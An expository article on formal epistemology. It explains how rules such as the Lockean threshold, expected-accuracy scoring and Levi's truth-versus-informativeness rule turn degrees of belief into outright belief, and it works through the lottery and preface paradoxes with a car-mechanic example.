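# From Degrees of Belief to Yes-or-No Belief: Expected-Utility, Stability and Tracking Rules

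## Credences, outright beliefs and the lottery paradox

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and rational belief, distinguish two forms of opinion. An outright belief is a yes-or-no attitude in which a person takes a proposition to be true. A credence is a degree of belief, usually written as a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is complete confidence that the proposition is true and 0 is complete confidence that it is false. A person can believe two things outright and be surer of one than the other. Jackson's survey *The relationship between belief and credence* (2020) gives the example of someone who believes both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny, with credences of about 0.9999 and 0.9.

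Since the 1960s, philosophers and logicians have looked for rules that determine which propositions a rational person with given credences should believe outright. The obvious rule is to believe whatever is probable enough. In 1961, Henry Kyburg used a lottery to show that this rule, combined with ordinary logic, leads to a contradiction. Many later proposals began as attempts to avoid this contradiction.

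### Why have outright beliefs at all?

Suppose a mechanic concludes that a flat battery is keeping a car from starting. The mechanic orders a new battery, tells the owner what is wrong and stops testing other parts, treating the conclusion as settled in planning, assertion and further reasoning. With credences alone, the mechanic would have to consider every remaining possibility in every later decision, and the number of possibilities grows quickly. Twenty separate yes-or-no matters combine in 2^20 ways, a little over a million, and a full set of credences assigns a number to each. Julia Staffel, one of the philosophers whom Jackson surveys, similarly argues that beliefs let agents with finite capacities leave small possibilities of error out of their reasoning. Lara Buchak argues, on different grounds, that praise and blame require belief and cannot rest on high credence alone.

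Other philosophers think we can do without outright belief. The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey wrote in 1970 that Frank Ramsey, a pioneer of the theory of degrees of belief, had "sucked the marrow out of the ordinary notion", though Jeffrey allowed that something of value might remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* includes the remark along with Mark Kaplan's more pointed version, the "Bayesian challenge". Standard decision theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how good the act's possible outcomes are, weighted by the agent's credences. This calculation doesn't use outright beliefs. If they recommend the same act as the credences, they are superfluous, and if they recommend a different act, the credences look like the better guide. For example, somebody with a credence of 0.95 in a proposition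 who simply treated it as true would accept a bet that pays one dollar if it is true and costs a million if it is false, at an expected loss of nearly 50,000 dollars.

That is a strong case against letting outright beliefs guide every choice. It is a weaker case against using them as a working simplification that we reconsider when the stakes are high. Part of its appeal may also be due to timing, because nobody had developed a comparable theory of decision from outright beliefs when Kaplan wrote. Hanti Lin took a first step toward one in 2013 by proving a theorem that relates beliefs and desires to preferences among acts.

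Not everybody takes credences as the starting point, either. Richard Holton denies that people can form them at all. Jonathan Weisberg, in *Belief In Psyontology* (2020), surveys work in cognitive psychology and concludes that people have both kinds of attitude, neither more fundamental than the other. Roger Clarke's contribution to Clarke and Staffel's *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* (2022) treats credence as a generalisation of belief, as the ellipse is of the circle. A good rule is still worth looking for whichever side one takes in most of these disagreements, because even a person who thinks that belief is nothing more than credence sometimes has to answer a question with a yes or a no.

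### Questions, credences and conditioning

A question, in the technical sense, is a set of mutually exclusive possibilities of which exactly one is true. Each possibility is an answer. The mechanic's question is what keeps the car from starting, and before reaching any conclusion the mechanic considers three answers, with these credences:

| Answer | Fault | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The battery is flat | 0.60 |
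| H2 | The starter motor has failed | 0.22 |
| H3 | The fuel pump has failed | 0.18 |

These three numbers are enough to distinguish the main rules for belief. A proposition is any set of answers, and it is true when the set contains the true answer. For example, "The battery or the starter motor is at fault" is the set containing H1 and H2.

On the usual view, rational credences obey the axioms of probability. Michael Titelbaum lists three in the opening chapter of Pettigrew and Weisberg's *The Open Handbook of Formal Epistemology* (2019): no credence is negative, a logical truth has credence 1, and the credence that one of two incompatible propositions is true is the sum of their credences. The credences in the answers to a question therefore add to 1. The mechanic's credence is 0.82 in "H1 or H2", 0.78 in "H1 or H3", and 0.40 in "H2 or H3".

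New evidence changes credences by conditioning. The agent sets the credence of every answer that the evidence excludes to 0 and rescales the others so that they again add up to 1. If the mechanic tests the fuel pump and finds it working, H3 drops out. The credences 0.60 and 0.22 remain, and dividing each by their total, 0.82, gives about 0.73 for H1 and 0.27 for H2. If the mechanic had instead found the battery fully charged, H2 would have risen to 0.22/0.40 = 0.55 and H3 to 0.45. The general formula for the credence in a proposition X given evidence E is

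c(X | E) = c(X and E) / c(E),

which makes sense only when c(E) is above 0. Conditioning leaves the ratio between any two surviving answers as it was: H1 is 30/11 times as probable as H2 both before and after the test of the pump.

### Belief sets and acceptance rules

An agent's belief set contains all the propositions the agent believes outright at one time. It is consistent if at least one answer makes all of them true. It satisfies closure if it contains everything that follows logically from its members. Closure is an idealisation, since no actual person sees every consequence of what they believe. Its defenders offer it as a standard for rational belief.

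Closure also makes belief sets easy to describe. An agent whose beliefs are closed believes the conjunction of them all. This conjunction is the agent's strongest belief. It entails all the others and amounts to a list of the answers the agent has not ruled out. A mechanic whose strongest belief is "H1 or H2" has ruled out the fuel pump and suspends judgement between the battery and the starter motor.

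An acceptance rule is a function that takes an agent's credences and returns a belief set. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, defines it more narrowly, as a function from credences to a strongest belief. That definition is convenient where closure holds, but it excludes rules that violate closure, including the simplest acceptance rule.

### The Lockean rule and the lottery paradox

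The Lockean rule is to believe a proposition exactly when its credence is at least some fixed threshold t. Richard Foley named the idea after John Locke, who made similar remarks in the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. The threshold lies above 1/2, so that nobody who follows the rule can believe both a proposition and its negation, and below 1, so that belief does not require certainty. A higher threshold makes the believer more cautious. Philosophers disagree about where in that range the threshold should lie, though one can derive a value from how good it is to have true beliefs and how bad it is to have false ones.

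Now take a fair lottery with n tickets, exactly one of which will win. The credence that any given ticket will lose is 1 − 1/n. This reaches the threshold t as soon as n is at least 1/(1 − t). For a threshold of 0.95 that means 20 tickets, and for 0.99 it means 100. In a lottery of that size or larger, the Lockean rule has the following consequences:

1. The agent believes that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for every ticket.
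2. By closure, the agent believes the conjunction: every ticket will lose.
3. The agent is certain that some ticket will win, and so believes that too.

The belief set now contains a proposition and its negation, although the underlying credences are coherent. The beliefs in steps 1 and 3 are inconsistent even without closure, since no outcome of the lottery could make them all true. Closure turns this inconsistency into belief in a contradiction, from which every proposition follows. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the same problem arises in a larger lottery. With a low threshold, a very small lottery is enough, such as one with three tickets for a threshold of 0.6.

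Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, identify more exactly where deductive closure fails. A Lockean belief set always contains the consequences of each single belief in it, because a proposition is never more probable than what it entails. Closure can fail only when the agent conjoins several beliefs, each of which brings its own risk of error. The same work shows that a set of n equally likely answers causes no such failure if the threshold is above (n − 1)/n, which reverses the lottery calculation. With a threshold that high, however, the agent can believe only that one of the n answers is true, which the agent knew from the start.

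The threshold rule can also make an agent lose a belief after learning something compatible with it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent has credence 0.6 that Alice owns a certain Ford, 0.3 that Bob owns it, and 0.1 that nobody in the office does. With a threshold of 0.8, the agent believes that Alice or Bob owns it, since the credence in that is 0.9. If the agent then learns that Alice does not own it, conditioning lowers the credence in "Alice or Bob" to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and the agent no longer believes it. Some theorists regard this as a defect in the rule, while others think it is correct because most of the support for "Alice or Bob" came from Alice.

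### The preface paradox

David Makinson published a companion puzzle in 1965. An author has researched a book carefully and believes every claim in it, but writes in the preface that the book surely contains an error, because even careful authors make mistakes. By closure, the author should believe the conjunction of all the claims, and therefore that the book contains no error.

Silva, in *The Lockean Thesis*, takes twelve independent claims with a probability of 0.9 each and finds that their conjunction has a probability of about 0.28. With twenty-two such claims, the probability that at least one is false is 0.90. Under a Lockean threshold of 0.9, someone who writes a book containing those twenty-two claims would therefore believe each of them and also believe that at least one is false.

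The preface paradox is harder than the lottery to resolve by believing less. It is not strange to refuse to believe that a particular lottery ticket will lose and to say only that it very probably will. An author who did the same with every claim in the book would believe nothing in it. The two paradoxes also challenge different halves of the Lockean rule. One way out of the lottery is to deny that high credence is sufficient for belief. In the preface, anyone who keeps both closure and the author's individual beliefs must accept belief in a conjunction that is probably false, and so deny that high credence is necessary. Makinson himself later blamed conjunction, as an unreliable rule for uncertain reasoning, in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012).

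Buchak raises a difficulty that does not depend on conjunction. A bus hits a parked car at night. In one version, the blue company runs 90% of the buses in the area, and there is no other evidence. In another, two companies run equal numbers of buses, and a witness who is right 90% of the time reports that the bus was blue. The credence that a blue bus hit the car is 0.9 in both versions, but Buchak holds that only the witness's report makes outright belief reasonable. Courts likewise hesitate to convict on statistics alone. If Buchak is right, the objection applies to every acceptance rule that takes only credences as input, because such a rule has to treat the two versions alike. Some defenders of the Lockean rule reply that belief on purely statistical evidence is rational.

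### The demands that collide

The lottery brings three demands into conflict: credences should obey the probability axioms, beliefs should be closed and consistent, and an agent should believe a proposition exactly when their credence in it reaches one fixed threshold below 1. Each demand looks reasonable alone, but nobody can meet all three in every lottery.

Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory is one of the few proposals that change the probability axioms. It replaces probabilities with whole-number grades of disbelief, which yield closed and consistent belief sets. Another proposal raises the threshold for belief to 1, so that believing a proposition means being certain of it. This secures closure and consistency, but an agent who is certain of a proposition should accept the million-to-one bet on it. The agent can also never lose the belief by conditioning, since evidence with a positive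 probability leaves a credence of 1 unchanged.

Hannes Leitgeb keeps closure and consistency but lets the threshold vary with the agent's credences and the way the question is divided. He requires the strongest belief to be stable, meaning that it stays probable on any evidence consistent with it. Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly also keep closure and consistency, but drop the threshold for whole propositions. They reject an answer when it is too improbable relative to the most probable one, so that revising the beliefs directly tracks, or gives the same result as, conditioning the credences first. Rules that choose a whole answer by weighing truth against informativeness also give up the fixed threshold, because an answer's informativeness then counts as well as its probability.

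Kyburg instead gave up closure under conjunction. Most defenders of the Lockean rule have done the same, including those who derive its threshold by assessing each proposition's expected accuracy separately. Some of them add that a rational person's beliefs need not even be jointly consistent.

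## Judging each proposition by its expected accuracy

Defenders of the Lockean rule who give up closure must still explain what sets the threshold. One answer treats each belief as a bet on the truth. William James wrote in 1896 that anyone who wants knowledge has two aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors. These aims compete, because believing more propositions captures more truths but also risks more errors. Once we put a number on how much each aim matters, we can calculate how confident someone should be in a proposition before believing it.

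### From the values of truth and error to a threshold

Suppose a true belief is worth T, a false belief costs F, and suspending judgement is worth 0, where T and F are both positive. For an agent with credence c in a proposition, the expected value of believing it is

cT − (1 − c)F.

This is above 0, so that believing beats suspending judgement, exactly when

c > F/(T + F).

The two options tie when c equals F/(T + F). This threshold depends only on the ratio of F to T. If a false belief is three times as bad as a true one is good, F = 3T and the threshold is 0.75. If F = T, it is 0.5. A threshold of 0.99 implies that one false belief is as bad as 99 true ones are good.

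With T = 1 and F = 3, the expected value of believing a proposition simplifies to 4c − 3. For the mechanic with the car that won't start, this gives:

| Proposition | Credence | Expected value of believing it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1, H2 or H3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Believe |
| Not H3 (H1 or H2) | 0.82 | 0.28 | Believe |
| Not H2 (H1 or H3) | 0.78 | 0.12 | Believe |
| H1 (battery) | 0.60 | −0.60 | Do not believe |
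| Not H1 (H2 or H3) | 0.40 | −1.40 | Do not believe |
| H2 (starter motor) | 0.22 | −2.12 | Do not believe |
| H3 (fuel pump) | 0.18 | −2.28 | Do not believe |

The mechanic knows that one of the three parts is at fault, and believes that the starter motor is fine and that the fuel pump is fine, but does not believe that the battery is flat. These beliefs are consistent, since a flat battery would make them all true, but they are not closed under logical consequence.

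### The Easwaran–Dorst theorem

Scoring whole belief sets leads to the same verdicts. Easwaran (2015) proved this in *Dr. Truthlove*, and Dorst used the theorem to defend the Lockean rule in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*. For each answer that might be true, a belief set scores T for every true belief minus F for every false one. According to the theorem, a belief set has the highest expected score exactly when the agent's credence is at least F/(T + F) in everything the agent believes and at most F/(T + F) in everything else. The proof uses the fact that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so an agent can maximise the total by settling each proposition separately, as in the table. The mechanic's three beliefs have an expected score of 1.40, and no other belief set does better.

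The theorem assumes extensionality, meaning that the score for believing a proposition depends only on whether it is true. This gives every proposition the same T and F, and so the same threshold. The theorem also assumes additivity, which means that the score of a belief set is the sum of the scores of its members. Without additivity, the value of believing H1 could depend on what else the mechanic believes.

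Dorst also assumes that the agent may choose any set of propositions, closed or not, on the grounds that requirements of rationality should follow from the pursuit of accuracy rather than restrict it from the start. Carl Hempel, Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher also derived beliefs from the value of truth, but they required closure, and Dorst thinks this is the only reason they didn't arrive at the Lockean rule. If the mechanic had to choose among closed belief sets, the best one on the present scoring would have "H1 or H2" as its strongest belief and an expected score of 1.28, which is 0.12 lower than the best score without that restriction.

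Dorst also holds that error matters more than truth, so F is greater than T. The theorem is true without this condition, which keeps the threshold above 1/2.

The credences must also obey the probability axioms. Accuracy theorists usually defend the axioms by a dominance argument, on which, for any credences that violate them, some other credences are more accurate whichever answer is true. Pettigrew (2015), in *Accuracy and the credence-belief connection*, finds a gap in this argument when the agent also has outright beliefs. If beliefs must follow credences by the Lockean rule, moving to the more accurate credences can change the beliefs too, possibly for the worse. Dorst replies that the agent first does better by making the credences probabilistic with the beliefs held fixed, and only afterwards do those credences give the agent a reason to revise the beliefs.

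### Thresholds that vary

A single probability threshold doesn't fit the way people ordinarily talk about belief very well. Dorst would say "I think so" if asked whether three tosses of a fair coin will produce at least one head, which has a probability of 0.875. But if told that a new particle has a 0.9 probability of existing, Dorst would wait for more data before thinking that it exists. No fixed threshold allows both responses, because the particle's existence is more probable than the head.

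Dorst solves this by dropping extensionality. How good it is to be right about a proposition, and how bad it is to be wrong, depends on the proposition and on the purpose of the inquiry. A physicist who wants to know whether black holes destroy information gains little from a true belief about waste disposal units, but a detective looking for a murder weapon might gain a lot. So in a given context each proposition p has its own values T_p and F_p, and the same proof gives it its own threshold, F_p/(T_p + F_p).

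In one of Dorst's examples, Steve holds 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery and 520 other people hold one each. Asked who will win, most people would say they think Steve will, although he will probably lose. Dorst supposes that the value of truth, T, is 1 and the penalty for error, F, is initially 2, which gives a threshold of 2/3, and that asking who will win lowers F. Once F falls just below 0.923, the threshold for "Steve will win" drops below 0.48, his chance of winning. If one rival holds the other 520 tickets, the threshold only has to fall below 0.52 for the answer to be the rival. If Steve holds 5 tickets and 995 people hold one each, the natural response is "I have no idea", because F would have to shrink to about 1/199 of T before "Steve will win" met the threshold.

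The mechanic's case works the same way. If the car's owner asks which part the mechanic thinks has failed, and the penalty for naming the wrong part falls from 3 to just under 1.5, the threshold for H1 falls below 0.60. The mechanic now believes H1 along with not-H2 and not-H3, so the belief set happens to be closed.

Dorst rules out believing both a proposition and its negation, even when thresholds are below 1/2. He requires the value of truly believing p to be less than the penalty for falsely believing not-p, and likewise with p and not-p swapped. If the threshold for p is t, the threshold for not-p is then above 1 − t, so no probabilistic credences can meet both thresholds.

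The greater worry is that a rule with a separate threshold for every proposition rules out almost nothing. Someone could believe that it will rain and snow without believing that it will snow, and we could describe this as a higher threshold for snow. Dorst answers that the thresholds can't be chosen freely, because they come from the priorities of the inquiry. That is a fair answer, but it means that a theory of those priorities, rather than the theorem, must supply the missing restrictions. Easwaran notes that once values vary between propositions, believing a proposition no longer guarantees believing each of its consequences. The guarantee returns if believing a consequence is never worth less when it is true, or worse when it is false, than believing the proposition that entails it.

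Dorst thinks the assumption of additivity can be dropped as well. Suppose the value of a belief depends on the agent's other beliefs, and the agent forms beliefs one at a time. The last proposition has a threshold, determined by how much believing it would add to the score if it is true and subtract if it is false. But the order in which the agent considers propositions shouldn't affect what it is rational to believe, just as renumbering the questions in an exam shouldn't change which answers to give. Dorst concludes that every proposition has a threshold that is independent of the agent's other beliefs.

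Someone who thinks we should assess beliefs together can resist this conclusion. Suppose a closed belief set adds a bonus of 0.2 to the mechanic's score. A mechanic who first came to believe not-H3 would stop there, because adding not-H2 would lose the bonus, which raises the threshold for not-H2 to 0.80. A mechanic who began with not-H2 would add not-H3, because 0.82 exceeds 0.80. The order matters, as Dorst warns. But a mechanic who compares complete belief sets doesn't consider propositions in any order, and would choose the closed set, which scores 1.48, over the set with both beliefs, which scores 1.40. Dorst can object that the bonus rewards closure and has nothing to do with accuracy, but the argument then depends on the claim that accuracy is all that matters.

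### Is the failure of closure harmless?

If accuracy is all that matters, the case for tolerating beliefs that are not closed, or even consistent, is straightforward. The author in the preface paradox, for example, has a credence of 0.9 in each of twenty-two independent claims. With T = 1 and F = 3, believing each claim has an expected value of 0.6, and believing that at least one of them is false has nearly the same expected value. Giving up any one of these beliefs would make the others consistent but lower the total expected value by about 0.6. Adding belief in the conjunction of all the claims would lower it by about 2.6.

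Inconsistent beliefs can even bring a sure gain. Easwaran considers three equally likely answers and an agent who believes, of each answer, that it is false. Two of these beliefs are bound to be true and one false. If a true belief gains T = 1 and a false belief loses F = 1.5, the three beliefs score 0.5 in total whichever answer is true, while suspending judgement on all three would score 0. The agent therefore knows that holding all three beliefs is better than suspending judgement on them, despite also knowing that one is false.

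Littlejohn, in *Who Cares What You Accurately Believe?*, makes a similar point using evidence. Someone memorises a phone book, then finds a torn errata slip that reports an error but is missing the part that gives its location. The person still has good evidence for each entry, and also has good evidence that one of them is wrong. Littlejohn (2024) later argues that, on at least one important notion of belief, a thinker can rationally hold beliefs while knowing that they entail a contradiction.

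Under the Lockean rule, an agent still believes whatever follows from any single belief, and Easwaran shows that considerations of accuracy also support this when the values are fixed. If p entails q, an agent who believes p but not q could believe q instead, which would score higher if q is true and p is false, and the same otherwise.

We often want to combine several beliefs to reach a conclusion. A mechanic who has ruled out the starter motor and the fuel pump wants to infer that the battery is flat and order a new one. Dorst accepts that Lockean beliefs can't serve as premises in such inferences and gives that role to being sure. Being sure means having a credence of 1 in the context at hand, so it preserves closure. Dorst also notes that "I think it'll rain, but I'm not sure it will" sounds natural, which suggests that thinking something is only making one's best guess.

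This is a plausible account of the word "think", but it is less useful to anyone who wanted outright belief to simplify reasoning. The mechanic is not sure which part has failed, so has to go back to the credences to decide whether to order the battery. Dorst would accept this, since he thinks belief is just sufficient credence.

Hewson (2021), in *Accurate believers are deductively cogent*, argues instead that people who care about the accuracy of their beliefs will have consistent beliefs and will believe whatever follows logically from those beliefs taken together. Hewson replaces the usual test, which compares belief sets from no particular point of view, with one that depends on what the agent already believes.

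### Can accuracy be the only value?

Veritism is the claim that accuracy is the only fundamental epistemic value. Steinberger (2018), in *Accuracy and epistemic conservatism*, argues that veritists cannot justify counting error as worse than truth is good. When a fair coin is tossed, believing both that it will land heads and that it will land tails scores T − F however it lands, while suspending judgement on both scores 0. Suspending judgement is better if F is greater than T. But if T is 2 and F is 1, believing both is guaranteed to score 1, so suspending judgement is irrational.

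Dorst takes it as evident that believing both is less accurate than believing neither, and infers that F must exceed T. Siscoe gives essentially the same argument in *Accuracy Across Doxastic Attitudes*, a survey of this research. Steinberger objects that the argument is circular, because there is no measure of accuracy until someone has chosen T and F, so a judgement about which option is more accurate cannot guide that choice.

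Veritists also cannot object that one of the two contradictory beliefs must be false, because the same is true of the author's beliefs in the preface paradox, which they accept. Nor can they appeal to the lack of evidence about the coin. Evidence may fix both credences at 0.5, but it does not fix the values of T and F, and if those values set the threshold at 1/3, an agent should believe both propositions.

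Easwaran's subtler defence treats F > T as a matter of how we name attitudes. Suppose an attitude to p scores 2 if p is true and −1 if p is false, and lacking it scores 0. Only differences between scores affect the choice, so we can instead say that having the attitude scores 0 and that lacking it scores −2 if p is true and 1 if p is false. Lacking the attitude now looks like disbelieving p, with the penalty for being wrong twice the reward for being right. Someone who has the original attitude to both heads and tails has ruled out neither.

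Steinberger replies that the renaming works only for agents with two attitudes, believing a proposition and not believing it. To extend it to agents who can believe, disbelieve or suspend judgement, Easwaran requires them to believe a proposition exactly when they disbelieve its negation. An agent who believed both heads and tails would then have to believe and disbelieve heads at once, so this requirement excludes contradictory beliefs by stipulation. Easwaran also has to assume that T and F differ.

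Hewson argued in a 2020 reply to Steinberger that veritists can exclude contradictory beliefs by slightly changing the dominance conditions, without assuming that error is worse. Veritists could also accept requirements of rationality that do not come from accuracy, although Dorst would then need a new reason for leaving out closure. A third option is to follow James and let people weigh truth against error according to their temperament.

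Steinberger's objection is to the larger claim that the pursuit of accuracy explains why everyone's threshold should be above 1/2. It does not affect the theorem, which holds for any positive T and F. Someone who in fact minds error three times as much as they value truth still has a threshold of 0.75.

### Sure losses and dominated plans

The Lockean rule also has a defence that starts from beliefs alone. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to an agent, that together lose money whatever happens. In 2021 Daniel Rothschild extended the idea to outright belief. An agent with threshold t who believes p will pay t dollars for a bet that returns one dollar if p is true, and an agent who does not believe p will sell that bet for the same price. At a threshold of 0.75, someone who believes both p and not-p pays $1.50 for a pair of bets that returns $1. The mechanic's failure of closure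 causes no such loss. A mechanic who buys bets on not-H2 and not-H3 and sells one on H1 gains 25 cents whichever part has failed.

Rothschild proved that an agent is safe from Dutch books exactly when some probability function gives at least t to everything the agent believes and at most t to everything else. *Dutch Strategies, Accuracy-Dominance, Lockean Beliefs, and their Plannings* (Rooyakkers 2025) extends the result to belief plans. A belief plan specifies which belief set to adopt on each possible piece of evidence, exactly one of which will arrive.

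Plans are necessary because requiring people to avoid sure losses over time would be too demanding. Someone who believes p today and not-p tomorrow will buy a bet on each and lose money, even if excellent evidence prompted the change. Rooyakkers therefore considers bets that the agent accepts in advance and that are called off if the evidence does not arrive.

Rooyakkers first proves that a plan maximises expected accuracy exactly when it follows the Lockean rule with conditional credences. For each piece of evidence E with positive credence, the agent plans to believe every proposition whose credence given E is above t and none whose credence given E is below t. At exactly t, either plan is allowed. The proof assumes finitely many propositions, probabilistic credences, and an additive and extensional accuracy measure that penalises a false belief more than it rewards a true one. The printed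 definition gives not believing a proposition the same score as disbelieving it, which would put the threshold at 1/2 for any T and F, but the proof gives not believing a score of 0, as Dorst does.

The mechanic is about to test the fuel pump. If the pump works (not-H3), the mechanic's credence that the starter motor is fine (not-H2) will fall from 0.78 to 0.73. The result therefore implies that the mechanic should plan to stop believing not-H2 on learning not-H3. This is odd, because the mechanic already believes not-H3.

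The main theorem is that an agent is safe from Dutch books made up of ordinary and called-off bets exactly when the same probability function fits both the agent's present beliefs and its plan. Rooyakkers also proves that when no single function fits both, there is an additive measure with threshold t on which a rival combination of beliefs and plans scores higher whatever happens.

The word "some" makes this weaker than the usual dominance argument about credences, in which non-probabilistic credences do worse on every legitimate measure. The measure here may give some propositions more weight than others. Easwaran describes a set of beliefs about four answers that no rival set dominates when all propositions count equally, but that a rival set dominates when one proposition counts double. Rooyakkers argues that being dominated on one legitimate measure is enough to show that an agent is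 irrational, provided that other beliefs were available that are not dominated on any legitimate measure. An agent with good reason to weigh the propositions equally may not be persuaded. Even a successful dominance argument may only rule out options. Daoust (2020) separates the claim that we ought to be consistent from the weaker claim that we ought not to be inconsistent, and reads Easwaran as making the weaker one.

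Rooyakkers acknowledges that safety from Dutch books also falls short of the Lockean rule because the probability function that fits the beliefs need not be the agent's own. A mechanic with credences of 0.60, 0.22 and 0.18 could believe that the starter motor has failed (H2), and everything that follows from it. No bookmaker could exploit those beliefs, because they fit a function that gives H2 a probability of 0.9. The expected-accuracy argument excludes them because it evaluates beliefs by the mechanic's actual credences.

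## Choosing a whole answer: truth against informativeness

Scoring each proposition separately lets the mechanic believe that the starter motor and the fuel pump are both fine without believing that the battery is flat. A second way of applying expected utility prevents this by having the mechanic choose a single strongest belief about the question and believe whatever follows from it, so closure holds automatically. With three answers there are eight options: name one part (three ways), narrow the fault down to two parts (three ways), leave all three open, or accept a contradiction. Choosing among them requires a measure of how good each option is.

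### Why truth alone is not enough

Suppose a strongest belief scores 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Its expected score is then its credence, which is 0.60 for H1, 0.82 for "H1 or H2" and 1 for "one of the three parts has failed". The mechanic therefore does best by believing only what was certain from the start, and the same holds for anyone on any question. A penalty for error favors this uninformative answer even more. *Guessing as Compression* notes that if only probability counted, "Some country will win the world cup" would be a great guess, and someone who glimpsed a small bird should prefer "a sparrow or an ostrich" to "a sparrow".

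The philosopher of science Carl Hempel responded in the early 1960s by giving weight to content, meaning how much a hypothesis rules out. On his proposal, accepting a hypothesis with content m gains m if it is true and loses m if it is false. At credence c, the expected value is m(2c − 1), which is positive exactly when c is above 1/2. Isaac Levi devised the same theory independently. In *Potential Answers*, Olsson (2006) points out that it allows the agent only to accept one complete answer or suspend judgement altogether. Someone with credences of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 in three answers would have to suspend judgement completely, despite being 90% sure that the third is wrong.

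### Levi's rule

In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), Levi let the agent accept any disjunction of answers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism*, he thought a disinterested researcher has two goals, truth and "relief from agnosticism", and that researchers may balance them differently.

Give truth a weight α, above 0 and at most 1, and give informativeness the remaining weight, 1 − α. If a question has n answers and A leaves |A| of them open, the simplest measure of A's informativeness is the share of answers it rules out, 1 − |A|/n. The expected utility of accepting A is then

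αp(A) + (1 − α)(1 − |A|/n).

Dividing by α and subtracting a constant doesn't change which option is best. If we write q for (1 − α)/α, this leaves

p(A) − q|A|/n.

Levi calls q the agent's boldness. Each answer that A leaves open contributes its credence minus q/n to the formula's total. The agent therefore does best by keeping every answer with credence above q/n and rejecting every answer with credence below it. An answer with credence exactly q/n doesn't change the total, and Levi keeps it.

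For the mechanic, with credences of 0.60, 0.22 and 0.18, three levels of boldness give these expected utilities:

| Strongest belief | q = 0.5 | q = 0.6 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 (battery) | 0.43 | 0.40 | **0.27** |
| H2 (starter motor) | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.11 |
| H3 (fuel pump) | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| H1 or H2 | 0.49 | **0.42** | 0.15 |
| H1 or H3 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| H2 or H3 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.27 |
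| H1, H2 or H3 | **0.50** | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Contradiction | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When q is 1, the cut-off is 1/3, so the mechanic concludes that the battery is flat. When q is 0.6, the cut-off is 0.20, so the mechanic rejects only the fuel pump. When q is 0.5, the cut-off is about 0.17, so the mechanic suspends judgement.

Levi doesn't allow q to exceed 1. Suspending judgement scores 1 − q and accepting a contradiction scores 0, so an agent with q above 1 would rather believe a contradiction than suspend judgement. The limit also gives truth at least half the total weight.

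The inquirer may choose any q below that limit. Olsson imagines an inquirer predicting the colour of a liquid after a chemical reaction, with credences of 0.9 in red, 0.09 in white and 0.01 in blue. If q is 0.3, the cut-off is 0.10 and the inquirer predicts red without running the experiment. If q is 0.2, the inquirer concludes only that the liquid will be red or white, and may decide to run the experiment. This fits James's view that people may weigh truth against error differently. Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, describes friends who followed the same vote counts after the 2020 American election. Some believed Joe Biden would win and others withheld judgement, and one might think both responses were rational.

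Levi's utilities cover only the acceptance itself, not its consequences. Even if accepting a less probable and less informative hypothesis would get a scientist onto a project that yields many discoveries, under Levi's theory the scientist should still accept the more probable and informative one.

Olsson also objects to Levi calling every disjunction a potential answer to the inquirer's question. "Red or white" doesn't answer somebody who asks what colour the liquid will be, though it does answer a more modest question, namely what is the strongest conclusion the present evidence supports. The objection doesn't change the calculations, but it explains why a mechanic who has narrowed the fault down to two parts keeps testing.

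### Answering at a credence of 0.4

Suppose the mechanic has less evidence, and has credences of only 0.40 in the battery, 0.35 in the starter motor and 0.25 in the fuel pump. The car's owner asks which part has failed. Can the mechanic rationally answer "the battery", given that this is probably false?

On Levi's rule the answer is no. The cut-off can't exceed 1/3, so even the boldest mechanic has to leave the starter motor open. But this has little to do with H1's credence being only 0.40. If the other two credences were 0.30 each, a mechanic with q = 1 would reject both and accept H1.

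In *Guesswork*, Sophie Horowitz (2026) defends the answer for forced choices between two propositions, where the only aim is to choose a true one. A person may choose whichever option they consider at least as probable as the other. If someone has to choose between "the moon is made of green cheese" and "the next seven cars I see will all be green Toyotas", the second is the sensible choice, although it is almost certainly false. By the same standard, a mechanic forced to choose should pick "the battery" over "the starter motor", but "not the battery" over "the battery".

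Some philosophers deny that guesses can be rationally assessed. L. Jonathan Cohen called guessing "a substitute for proper reasoning". Horowitz replies that we often speak of good guesses and educated guesses, and that we could criticise someone for picking the exam answer that their evidence supports less. This reply is convincing for forced choices, but it doesn't cover cases where we may also answer "the battery or the starter motor", which Horowitz deliberately sets aside.

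*Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern 2021) examines which guesses sound natural. In one example, Latif has offers from four law schools, and of past applicants with the same choice, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to NYU. Asked where he will go, people can naturally guess "Yale" or "Yale or Harvard", but not "Harvard", "Yale or Stanford", or even "not Yale", which has a probability of 62%. Dorst and Mandelkern conclude that a guess may include any number of answers, provided that it never leaves out an answer more probable than one it includes.

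To explain this pattern, they also trade truth against informativeness, but they multiply where Levi adds. A false guess is worth 0, and a true guess is worth J^r, where r is the share of answers it rules out and J, which is at least 1, measures how much the guesser values informativeness. The expected value of guessing A is therefore

p(A) × J^r.

For the less certain mechanic, "the battery" has an expected value of 0.40 × J^(2/3), "the battery or the starter motor" has 0.75 × J^(1/3), and leaving all three parts open has 1. "The battery" is the best guess when J is above about 6.6, "the battery or the starter motor" is best when J is between about 2.4 and 6.6, and leaving all three open is best when J is below about 2.4. With the original credence of 0.60 in the battery, "the battery" becomes the best guess once J reaches about 2.6.

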